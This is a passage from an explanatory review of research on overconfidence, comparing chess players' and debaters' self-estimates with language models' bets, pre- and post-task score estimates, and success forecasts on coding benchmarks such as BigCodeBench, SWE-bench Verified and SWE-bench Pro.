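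Some players may be better than their rating, for example because they are improving quickly, so Heck and colleagues checked the ratings again later. After one year, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed, according to the paper's abstract. Young gives a lower figure, around 8% after both six and twelve months, but the abstract is the more direct source.

The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves the most, and the top-rated players were calibrated. David Dunning, a psychologist quoted in APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, has long argued that people who lack expertise also lack what they need to notice that they lack it. Luck may also contribute. It affects ratings, so many of the lowest-rated players have had bad luck and are somewhat better than their ratings.

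The ideal-game conjecture also fits these results. Weaker players blunder more, so if players ignored their own blunders, the weakest would overestimate themselves the most. They would also keep falling short of the rating they claimed, because blunders count in rated games. But players who simply think too highly of their chess would give the same answers, so the study tests overconfidence in general, not the conjecture.

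Comparing players' answers to the two kinds of question comes close to a better test. Asking about "true ability" encourages players to describe their chess at its best, while asking about imaginary matches has them simply predict their results. The two answers roughly agree, as they did when Tanner and Carlson asked people about exercise. However, "true ability" doesn't clearly mean play without blunders.

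Players also overestimate their results in real events with money at stake. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, asked players at a 2005 open tournament in Sintra, Portugal, what share of the field they would finish ahead of, and offered up to 10 euros for an accurate forecast. On average, players placed themselves six to seven percentiles too high, and stronger players made smaller errors. Although the organizers had posted everyone's rating at the entrance, players did not make full use of what they knew about the competition. They would have forecast better if they had, so part of the error came from paying too little attention to their opponents.

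### Debates that both sides expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, applied the adding-up test to language models. They ran 60 debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, on six policy motions, such as requiring the G20 countries to join a single carbon market. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing round. The two sides wrote their openings without seeing each other's, but in later rounds they could read all the speeches from earlier rounds. After each speech, the model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory, which the researchers treated as its estimate of its percentage chance of winning.

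Only one side can win a debate, so the bets of two calibrated opponents should add up to about 100. The average bet rose from 72.9 after the opening to 77.7 after the rebuttal and 83.3 after the closing speech, so the two sides' bets added up to about 146, then 155, then 167. Both sides' final bets were above 50 in all 60 debates and above 75 in 37 of them.

In these debates, a model might have believed it was better than its opponent, so Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself, under several sets of instructions. The table gives the average sum of the two sides' bets, which is twice the average bet.

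| Opponent and instructions | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 146 | 155 | 167 |
| A copy, described as equally able | 128 | 138 | 150 |
| A copy, with the odds given as exactly 50% | 100 | 112 | 114 |
| A copy, with both bets public | 127 | 139 | 148 |
| A copy, described as a highly skilled debater | 128 | 135 | 141 |
| A copy, with an instruction to consider why the opponent could win | 134 | 136 | 140 |

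Language models told that they were debating an equally able copy of themselves made an average opening bet of 64, even though this information implies about a 50% chance of winning. Most of the models gave the right number only when the prompt stated the odds. The average opening bet was then exactly 50, although individual models ranged from 36 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 57 (GPT-4o mini).

The effect of stating the odds may also be unreliable. The prompt printed for the public-bet debates includes the same statement that the chance of winning is exactly 50%, but the results tables list those debates as not including it. If the printed prompt is correct, the models' bets did not reflect the stated odds when the bets were public.

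Misjudging the opponent explains little of the excess. Models that believed they faced a highly skilled debater also made an average opening bet of 64, when they should have bet less than models that believed they faced an equal, and perhaps less than 50.

The average bet rose in every version of the experiment, which is hard to explain by an assumption of flawless execution. A model that left its own mistakes out of its first bet should become less confident as its weak arguments and the opponent's good replies appear in the transcript. The format of the speeches may be one reason for the rise. The rebuttal template included a passage headed "Why We Win", and the closing template asked for the strengths of the model's own case and the gaps in the opponent's, so the models had just argued for their own victory when they bet after these speeches. Asking them to consider why the opponent could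 win cut the rise from 11 points to 3, but it did not lower the opening bet.

Nobody knows who really won these debates. The researchers had a jury of six AI judges pick the winners, but it was unanimous in only 38% of the debates and gave the side opposing the motion 72% of the wins. Individual bets therefore can't be checked against results, but the two sides' bets still add up to 100 if they are calibrated, even when one side is favored. If the opposing side really has a 72% chance of winning, the proposing side has 28%.

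A more serious doubt is whether the bets are probabilities at all. Under the rules Prasad and Nguyen describe, each debater gets 100 tokens. The winner keeps its own bet and takes the opponent's, and the loser forfeits its bet. A larger bet never increases what a model can win, so a model trying only to maximize its tokens should bet nothing. Yet one model debating its copy expected the copy to bet a lot and concluded that it should bet the maximum itself. Such cases seem uncommon, though. Another model compared the bets with the private reasoning behind them and judged the bet too high for the reasoning in 3% of cases between different models and 12% of cases between equally able copies.

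People do much the same in debates. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. The models' opening bet against a copy of themselves was 64, and the chess players' claimed ratings imply an expected score of 0.63 against an opponent of equal strength. But the college debaters' estimates varied far more than the models' bets.

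### Estimates before and after a task

People and models differ more in how their estimates change once they have done the task. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared them in five studies between late 2023 and March 2025. In two of the studies, which were about other people's contests, ChatGPT and Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, predicted American football games and Oscar winners, then estimated how many of their predictions would be right. ChatGPT expected to get 67.1% of the football games right and got 66.4%, while Bard expected 65.7% and got 56.7%. For nine Oscar categories, Gemini expected 6.13 correct predictions on average and got 6.13, while people expected 4.29 and got 3.65. The models made few predictions, but they were clearly not overconfident about everything.

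In the other three studies, the participants estimated their own scores before and after performing. One study used a game of identifying quick sketches. Participants practiced on five sketches and learned the right answers, forecast their score on 20 more, named those without feedback, and then estimated how many they had got right. The two trivia studies followed the same pattern with two-choice questions, so guessing would get half of them right. All figures in the table are averages.

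| Task | Participant | Forecast before | Correct answers | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 drawings | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| 20 drawings | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| 20 drawings | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| 22 general trivia questions | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| 22 general trivia questions | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| 22 general trivia questions | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
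| 22 general trivia questions | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| 22 general trivia questions | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| 30 questions about one university | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| 30 questions about one university | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| 30 questions about one university | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| 30 questions about one university | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
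| 30 questions about one university | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

Gemini's result in the drawing game is the most extreme. Before predicting its score, it was told how it had done on five practice drawings. If it did as badly in the practice round as it did later, nearly all of those answers were wrong, yet it still expected to get half of the next 20 right. It got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards it estimated that it had got 14 right. It had received no feedback during the game, so its own answers were the only new information it had. ChatGPT's estimate also rose after the game, by almost three drawings, while people's estimates moved slightly closer to their real scores.

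The paper's results are more mixed than Bittel's Carnegie Mellon release, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, which reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards. Haiku's estimates of its own score became more accurate after both trivia tasks, and Sonnet's did after one. Sonnet had also forecast too low a score both times. People did not always improve. After the general trivia questions, they thought they had done worse than chance.

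An assumption of flawless execution can't explain much of this, because these tasks have so few steps. Gemini seems to have failed because it couldn't interpret the drawings, not because it slipped while carrying out a good plan. Its forecast of ten out of 20 also looks more like a noncommittal guess than a forecast of perfect performance.

Gemini's confidence did tend to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Its AUROC was 0.74, close to the 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.79 for people, but the 0.74 is imprecise because only about 28 of 600 answers were correct.

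### Opponents, judges and confident speech

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that psychologists distinguish overplacement, wrongly expecting to beat others, from overestimation, expecting too high a score. Bets on a debate measure overplacement, while an agent's forecast that it will complete a software task measures overestimation.

As tasks get harder, people's overconfidence about their rank can even move in the opposite direction from their overconfidence about their own answers. Park and Santos-Pinto describe earlier experiments in which people ranked themselves too high on easy tests and too low on hard ones. When people judge whether their own answers are correct, their overconfidence grows with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* finds the same growth in models, whose average confidence was 88% when 79% of their answers were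 right. A model that expects to win too many debates may therefore misjudge its success on a hard task by much more or much less.

An unclear standard of judging could also inflate the debate bets, because each side can read the criteria in its own favor. But chess players overestimate themselves too, even though chess has clear results. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) had models judge their own answers against those of other models on questions with objectively correct answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged that it had won 73% of the comparisons but had won 66%, a much smaller overestimate than in the debates. Weaker models underestimated themselves, often preferring another model's reasoning when their own answer was correct.

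This is the reverse of the pattern in chess. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), however, did find the chess pattern when it tested models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overestimated themselves, while GPT-4o's estimates were closer to its real performance. Whether weak models are the most overconfident seems to depend on what they are asked to judge.

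A habit of sounding confident would explain why the opening bets were the same against an equal as against a supposed expert. This habit could come from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six models before and after this training on the same multiple-choice questions. On average, the training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the probabilities the models gave to the answers by 0.13, and presenting the question as a chat added another 0.03. For the small Gemma 3 model, the two changes together raised ECE from 0.06 to 0.42. Not every model has this habit, though. Sonnet forecast too low a score in both trivia studies, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's average opening bet against an equally able copy of itself was only 43.

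The flawless-execution hypothesis doesn't predict a specific bet in a debate. If a model debating a copy of itself assumed that both would argue flawlessly, it would bet 50, because only one can win. A bet of 64 fits the hypothesis only if the model overlooks its own mistakes but still expects its opponent to make some. The hypothesis makes a clearer prediction when an agent works alone and an outside test decides the result.

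## Coding tasks: forecasts by the model that does the work

Programming tasks meet both conditions, because the model works alone and tests determine whether its code is correct. Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments in which the same model made the forecast and did the work. They began with tasks short enough to solve in a single reply.

### Forecasts before writing a function

The first experiment uses BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks. In each task, the model has to write a function from a description, the libraries to import and an example of the function's use. The researchers showed the model a task and asked it to reply with only its percentage chance of solving the task in one attempt. They told it not to solve the task yet and warned that failing it later would be a very costly mistake. The same model then attempted the task separately.

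When asked for a forecast, a model that reasons before it answers could write the whole function in its hidden reasoning, check it and then give a figure. It would then be judging finished work instead of forecasting. Barkan and colleagues therefore switched hidden reasoning off, so the results describe these models in a weaker form than the one people normally use for difficult code.

Switching off reasoning may also have added to the overconfidence. The prompt mentions a single attempt but not that the model must work without reasoning, so a model that usually reasons may have forecast its usual performance. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models were still overconfident in the second experiment, where the prompt rules out reasoning.

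Every model, whether from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude family, forecast a higher success rate than it achieved. Excluding two models added to the study late, all of them solved the same 271 tasks and none solved any of another 193, so their success rates were between 24% and 83%.

Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by their average score on four benchmarks. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up the ranking, and the models seemed to get better at telling which tasks they would solve (discrimination, measured by AUROC). The GPT and Llama models showed neither trend. Most models in the study discriminated better than chance, but most Claude models were worse at it than several GPT and Llama models.

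The flawless-execution hypothesis may explain some of the overconfidence here, but errors have little room to accumulate in a function written in one reply, which limits how much it can explain. If a function has 20 lines and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, the whole function is right 67% of the time, and the model has no chance to run it and repair it. If the model has a workable plan in 90% of cases, it would then succeed in 60%, and a forecast that ignored slips would be 30 points too high.

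A model can allow for its mistakes only if it has some sign of them. The probabilities it assigns to each piece of code as it writes are a poor guide to failure, judging by the results in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026). On two other collections of programming tasks, these probabilities typically averaged above 0.90 for both correct and incorrect programs, and in one collection the two averages differed by about 0.01. On BigCodeBench, some models assigned higher probabilities to code in programs that failed than in programs that worked.

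Before a model starts a task, it may have better information about its chances of success than its stated confidence reflects. Like the classifiers described earlier, those in *No Answer Needed* read a model's internal activity and predicted its success better than its stated confidence did. They made these predictions before the model began to answer. The researchers tested them on knowledge questions rather than code, though, and the classifiers may have detected only how hard each question was.

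### What a forecast that is too high can cost

Suppose a contract pays a reward r for success and charges a penalty c for failure. If the chance of success is p, the expected profit is

p × r − (1 − p) × c

which is positive only if p is greater than c / (r + c). With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 3, the agent should accept only if its chance of success is above 75%.

An agent that forecasts an 80% chance of success accepts this contract, because it expects to earn 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. If it succeeds only half the time, it earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.0 on average. Accepting was correct given the forecast, but the agent would have done better to decline and earn nothing. It overestimated its earnings by 1.2, which is its overconfidence (0.3) times the sum of the reward and penalty (4).

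The same forecast does no harm at some other penalties:

| Penalty for failure | Chance needed to accept | Decision at a forecast of 80% | Profit the agent expects | Average profit at a true chance of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | Accept | +0.7 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 75% | Accept | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 83% | Decline | 0 | 0 |

The agent's overconfidence leads to a bad decision only if the required chance of success lies between its true chance of 50% and its forecast of 80%, which here means a penalty between 1 and 4. At a penalty of 0.5, the agent is right to accept even at its true chance, and at a penalty of 5 it declines despite its overconfidence.

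Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) applied this rule to models' forecasts for BigCodeBench tasks in the forum post *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, which preceded the paper. They set the reward and the penalty to 1 and weighted the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. On average, a perfect forecaster would earn 0.5 per contract, and an agent that accepted every contract would earn nothing.

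The post compares two ways of using the forecasts. The first takes them at face value and accepts any contract with a forecast above 50%. Under this rule, GPT-4.1 would have accepted every contract and made zero profit. For the second, the researchers recalibrated the forecasts by choosing the threshold that would have earned the most, given the model's actual results. For GPT-4.1 this threshold was 97%, which in effect treats a 97% forecast as an even chance, and the profit rose to about 0.1.

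When half of the contracts are solvable, the average profit is half the difference between the share of solvable contracts that the agent accepts and the share of unsolvable contracts that it accepts. A profit of 0.1 therefore means a difference of 20 percentage points, such as accepting 60% of solvable contracts and 40% of unsolvable ones. This slightly overstates how well the agent tells them apart, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same results they scored it on.

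Recalibration helped only when the tasks were a mixture of easy and hard ones. A model that can solve nearly every task can do little better than accept every contract, and a model that can solve almost none should decline them all. Llama 3 70B, the weakest model in the comparison, made the highest profit because it was less overconfident than the others.

GPT-4.1's forecasts look much like a high default with a little information about the particular task. All of them were above 50%, and the most useful cutoff was near the top of the scale. A model that assumed it would execute flawlessly could produce the same pattern if its plans looked sound for nearly every task, as they might for short Python functions with detailed descriptions.

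### Nine contracts in a row

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues told each model that it was a software contractor whose goal was to maximize profit, and offered it nine BigCodeBench tasks one after another. For each task, the model stated its chance of success and then decided whether to accept. It earned $1 for a correct function, lost $1 for an incorrect one, and could learn from the results as it went.

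The model was told whether its code had passed on each contract it accepted, but got no result for those it declined. All earlier contracts, code and results remained in the conversation. The instructions also encouraged caution by telling the model to decline if it was not confident and to treat any earlier failure as a sign that it had been overconfident.

The researchers drew the contracts from the 271 tasks that all models had solved and the 193 that none had solved. Each sequence had nine contracts, each of either kind, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible orders, and each model went through all of them. A model could therefore learn from earlier results that about half of the contracts were beyond it, but not whether the next one would be. The researchers had built the sequences before GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, so they replaced the tasks that did not fit for these two models.

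GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing over the nine contracts. Its average forecast and the share of offers it accepted barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts somewhat but became much more selective. By the fifth contract it accepted about half of the offers, as a perfect forecaster would, and its profit rose.

The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. Greater ability did not guarantee this improvement, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, although half of the contracts were unsolvable.

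The models that improved got hardly any better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones, and Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not rise at all. Profit can grow even if a model's forecasts rank the contracts exactly as before, because the model can start using that ranking to choose which ones to accept. Suppose half the contracts are solvable, and a model at first accepts them all and earns nothing on average. If it later accepts only the contracts with its highest forecasts, which include 70% of the solvable ones and 30% of the unsolvable ones, its average profit rises to 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = $0.20 per contract. In the forum post, the researchers made GPT-4.1 more selective in the same way by raising its threshold to 97%.

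The way the researchers chose the contracts also gives some evidence about the cause of the overconfidence. Random slips would affect different models on different tasks. If ten models each slipped on half of their attempts, all ten would fail the same task about once in 1,000 tasks. That would be about one task in BigCodeBench, but the researchers found 193 that all ten failed.

Most of the unsolvable contracts must therefore have been hard for every model, for example because none knew how to solve them or because the description left out something the tests required. Some functions may also be so fiddly that every model slips. But forecasts that stay high for tasks no model can do are easier to explain if the models misjudged the tasks or gave high forecasts by default than if they ignored the chance of slips. One could check this by counting how often a model got an unsolvable task right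 when it accepted it again, since each such task came up about twelve times in the 512 sequences.

### Decisions that fit the forecasts

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their forecasts, and that the fault lay in the forecasts. In the first of two tests of this, they grouped each model's contracts by how much profit the model had at the time, from −$8 to +$8. At each profit level, they looked for the forecast threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds reproduced nearly all of every model's decisions. But a model that accepts almost everything passes this test easily, because a very low threshold reproduces its decisions.

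The second test asked whether the models behaved as if they valued more profit over less. A rational agent whose forecast is exactly at its threshold T should not care whether it accepts or declines. If w is its profit so far and u(w) is how much it values that profit, then

T × u(w + 1) + (1 − T) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model with no profit so far has a threshold of 80%. If u(0) is 0 and u(1) is 1, the equation gives u(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar counts four times as much as winning one. The researchers calculated u for each model this way and found that it always rose with profit, as it should for a rational agent.

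No model could have failed this second test, however. The equation can be rearranged to

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − T) / T) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

The first dollar has a value of 1 by definition, so every other dollar also has a positive value if the thresholds lie between 0% and 100%. The evidence for rational decisions therefore comes only from the first test.

With equal stakes, an agent that cares only about its average profit would have a threshold of 50%. The models' thresholds were higher, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, they attribute the gains of the Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 to increased risk aversion.

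A model that states an 80% chance of success but acts as if its chance were 50% would also look risk-averse. This could happen if its forecast assumed flawless execution but its decision allowed for mistakes. Sonnet 3.5 became much choosier while its forecasts fell only a little, which fits this explanation as well as risk aversion. It also fits the model simply following the instruction to decline when not confident.

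One could separate these explanations by offering the model a lottery ticket that wins $1 with a stated probability of 80% and otherwise loses $1. A model that declines contracts with a forecast of 80% because it is risk-averse would also decline the ticket, while one that declines them because it discounts its own forecasts would accept it.

Forecasts may also fit decisions closely because a model's stated confidence reflects how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models quiz questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The model did not know about this choice when it rated its confidence.

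In four models that answered without reasoning first, confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 predicted the model's choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with a median AUROC difference of 0.20. Stated confidence may therefore partly reflect how ready the model is to go ahead. If so, forecasts and decisions would agree even if the forecasts were poor estimates of success. Agreement was even more likely in the contract experiment, because the model wrote both in the same line.

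Barkan and colleagues also used only one penalty, so they could not test whether models become more careful when the penalty for failure is larger. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for a wrong answer to a quiz question from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models almost never declined to answer at any penalty. Their decisions mostly agreed with their stated confidence when the penalty was up to 5 times the reward, but only because that confidence was usually high enough to justify answering. When the penalty was 10 times the reward or more, agreement fell sharply on the harder questions.

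Wang and colleagues then calculated what would happen if an outside rule made rational decisions based on the models' own confidence. For Gemini 3 Flash on very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, the average score, scaled to the size of the penalty, rose from −0.52 to −0.17. This was still below the 0 it would have scored by declining every question, because its confidence was too high.

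The agent in the worked example, which accepts at a penalty of 3 because it forecasts an 80% chance of success, may therefore be more careful than real models. Many real models might also accept at a penalty of 10, even though they should decline based on their own forecast.

### Forecasts after every step of a longer task

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested agents on tasks that take many steps. They used 499 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects and require the agent to change existing code to fix a reported issue. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) per task, which was rarely too few. After each call, it forecast its chance of fixing the issue, and after submitting its work it gave a final estimate. The researchers told the agent that they were evaluating its forecasts, not its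 success.

An agent cannot fix an issue in a large project without first looking at the code, so hidden reasoning was no longer a problem and the researchers could include models that reason. They tested GPT-5.1 both with and without reasoning. For most models, forecasts did not improve as agents got to know a task, although the researchers had expected them to.

| Model | Overconfidence during the run | Discrimination (AUROC) during the run |
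|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Fell substantially | Improved |
| GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning | No substantial fall | Improved |
| GPT-5.1 with reasoning | No substantial fall | No steady improvement |
| Claude Sonnet models | Rose | Improved at first, then fell below its starting level |

All models were overconfident throughout. Only GPT-4o, the weakest at the tasks, became much less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made their forecasts more informative. Their confidence rose more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, but it kept rising and eventually undid the improvement. Several of them became better at telling successes from failures when they reviewed their submitted work, though not significantly better than after the first tool call.

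Models that reasoned were about as overconfident as the others or more so, and they were no better at telling successes from failures. This makes it less likely that the models in the first two experiments were overconfident only because they had no chance to reason.

The rise in the Sonnet models' confidence is hard to explain by an assumption of flawless execution. The final success rate across all tasks is fixed, so a calibrated agent's average forecast should stay level during the runs, with increases on some tasks offset by decreases on others.

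The agent from the earlier example has a workable plan 90% of the time and a 2% chance of a fatal error at each of 50 steps. If it assumes it will make no more errors but notices every error it has already made, its average forecast falls from 90% at the start to 54% halfway and 33% at the end. If it notices none, the average stays at 90%. Finding out whether the plan works wouldn't raise the average either, because increases in the forecast when the plan works would be offset by decreases when it doesn't.

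The average forecast started too high and then rose, and an assumption of flawless execution does not explain the rise. The agent may treat the amount of work it has done as a sign of success, or give more weight to encouraging results than to discouraging ones. It could also see its earlier forecasts in the conversation and may have adjusted upward from them. An assumption of flawless execution could still have made the first forecast too high, but so could a tendency to give high forecasts by default.

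Comparing the short functions with the longer repairs doesn't answer the question, because the repairs also require the agent to explore existing code, the two kinds of task use different forecast prompts, and some models could reason only in the repairs.

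## Software changes: forecasts by a second agent built on the same model

One way to avoid this problem is to compare forecasts for the same tasks at different points in the work. If agents forecast as if they would execute flawlessly, their overconfidence should shrink as fewer steps remain. Kaddour and colleagues collected forecasts for 100 software tasks before, during and after the work. One agent did the work, and a second agent built on the same model made the forecasts.

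### What the forecaster could see

The tasks are a random sample from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of changes to real software projects. The average task involves changing 107 lines across about four files. The working agent gets a description of the problem and takes up to about 15 minutes. Hidden tests then check whether its change is correct. Each model attempted each task once. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

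The success rate of the leading models on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

For each forecast, Kaddour and colleagues started a fresh agent that could read files, search the code and look through its history, but could not run or change anything. What else it saw depended on the stage:

- Before the run, it saw only the description and the unchanged code. The researchers did not let it run code because it might then have tried out a solution and judged that instead of the task.
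- During the run, it saw the working agent's record after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. The prompt asked whether the approach was sound, whether the agent had found the root cause and whether it seemed confused.
- After the run, it saw the description and the finished change, already applied to the code.
- In a variant of the last stage, the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

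| Model and success rate | Time of forecast | Average forecast | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the run | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | 25% of steps | 67% | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| | 50% of steps | 63% | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| | 75% of steps | 47% | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| | After the run | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the run | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
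| | 25% of steps | 87% | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| | 50% of steps | 80% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| | 75% of steps | 67% | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| | After the run | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the run | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| | 25% of steps | 58% | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| | 50% of steps | 37% | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| | 75% of steps | 17% | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| | After the run | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
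| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

All but one of the average forecasts are above the success rate. The forecasts made before and after the run, including those from the bug-finding prompt, had Brier scores between 0.26 and 0.77. An agent that always answered 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than all of them.

### Does it help to see the finished change?

In this study, all three models had a higher AUROC before the run, when they had seen only the task, than after it, even though reading the finished change should help a forecaster tell successes from failures. The paper presents this as a sign that less information tends to give better discrimination.

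The evidence for this is weak. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the run and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. None of the differences is statistically significant, and Gemini's is only 0.02. If chance alone decided the direction of each difference, all three would agree one time in four. One version of Kaddour and colleagues' abstract states the result without qualification, which goes beyond what 100 tasks can show.

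Seeing the finished change did not clearly improve the forecasts. One reason may be that a plausible-looking change reassures the forecaster. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the run, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success. It said the biggest risk was that the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath qutebrowser, without being able to look it up. After the run, a forecaster that saw the finished change gave it an 82% chance and judged that its "logic seems sound", but the change failed.

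The first forecaster worried about missing knowledge, not about mistakes in carrying out a plan. The finished change included a specific name, and the second forecaster accepted that name although it had no better way to check it than the first forecaster did.

Looking back on a run can be more useful when the result is visible, such as a key on a table, than when someone must judge from reading code whether it will pass hidden tests. The agents in *EmbodiedMonitor* judged their success more accurately after the run. They were doing simulated household tasks and received a picture and a list of visible objects after every action. In five of the eight models, confidence in the judgment (rather than in the task's success) also separated right judgments from wrong ones better at the end than at the start.

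Kaddour and colleagues also combined the forecasts from before and after the run. Taking the higher of the two gave GPT the most useful forecasts for choosing between tasks, with an AUROC of 0.68, the highest in the study, but left it overconfident by 44 points. Taking the lower one reduced the overconfidence to 29 points and the AUROC to 0.57.

### Doubt that does not separate successes from failures

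The forecasts fell steadily during the runs. The forecaster lost confidence in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet" and consider the doubt uninformative, because the average forecasts for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other.

After 75% of the steps, Claude's average forecast was 17%, ten points below its success rate. Its forecasts had fallen by 46 points on runs that went on to succeed and by 38 points on runs that went on to fail. Larger drops were therefore weakly correlated with success, whereas good forecasts would fall more on runs that fail. Gemini may be an exception to the general pattern, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. But with only 22 successes, a confidence interval as wide as the others would extend down to about 0.5, which is chance level.

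Assuming flawless execution never makes a forecast too low, so it can't explain Claude's 17%. Stating high numbers by default doesn't explain it either.

The material the forecaster reads may explain this better. A partial record includes failed commands, dead ends and unfinished work, and the prompt includes a question about signs of confusion. The finished change shows none of this, and Claude's average forecast for it was 61%. Claude apparently gave visible problems too much weight, and it could not tell which ones mattered.

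The Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested became more confident as they worked, but they were forecasting their own runs. The two studies also used different models, tasks and prompts, so using a second agent as the forecaster may not explain the different results.

Doubt during a run is sometimes informative. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, models changed their forecast of which requirements they would meet in only 12.5% of the cases where there was a previous forecast to compare. When they changed it, the share of correct forecasts rose by 36 to 59 percentage points, depending on the model.

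### Asking the forecaster to find bugs

After the run, the ordinary prompt asked for the probability that the change was correct. Kaddour and colleagues suspected that this question led agents to look for evidence that the change was correct. Their alternative prompt told the agent to find problems, such as edge cases, gaps and ways the change could fail.

One task, in the software behind the book catalog Open Library, shows how looking for bugs can help. The change added an identifier to the list of fields that a search retrieves. The ordinary forecaster judged it a small, sensible addition that matched the surrounding code and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding forecaster traced the data further and found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the results. It gave the change a 25% chance, and the change failed.

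Across all tasks, the bug-finding prompt lowered the average forecast by 12 to 15 points. The share of failed changes that received a forecast of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. However, most of the changes failed, so lower forecasts alone would improve these figures.

The researchers compared how far the forecasts fell for successful and failed changes, to test whether the prompt did more than lower every forecast. If the prompt helps the agent find real bugs, forecasts should fall more for the failed changes.

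| Model | Fall for successful changes | Fall for failed changes | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT, the prompt simply lowered every forecast by about the same amount, which recalibration with a fitted curve did better.

The prompt may have added real information for Gemini and Claude, but neither difference is statistically significant. The bug-finding agents also took 23.4 steps on average instead of 12.7 and cost $0.52 per change instead of $0.23, so any improvement may be due to more checking as well as the prompt's wording.

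Newer models reviewing simpler code make a different mistake: they reject correct programs more often than they accept buggy ones. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six current models judge short Python and Java programs, some with planted bugs. Asking for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict raised the share of correct programs that the models rejected by 5.4 percentage points. After Farrag relabeled programs that had been wrongly marked correct, the increase was about two points, from 3.7% to 5.9%. The share of buggy programs that the models accepted barely changed, from 1.0% to 0.8%.

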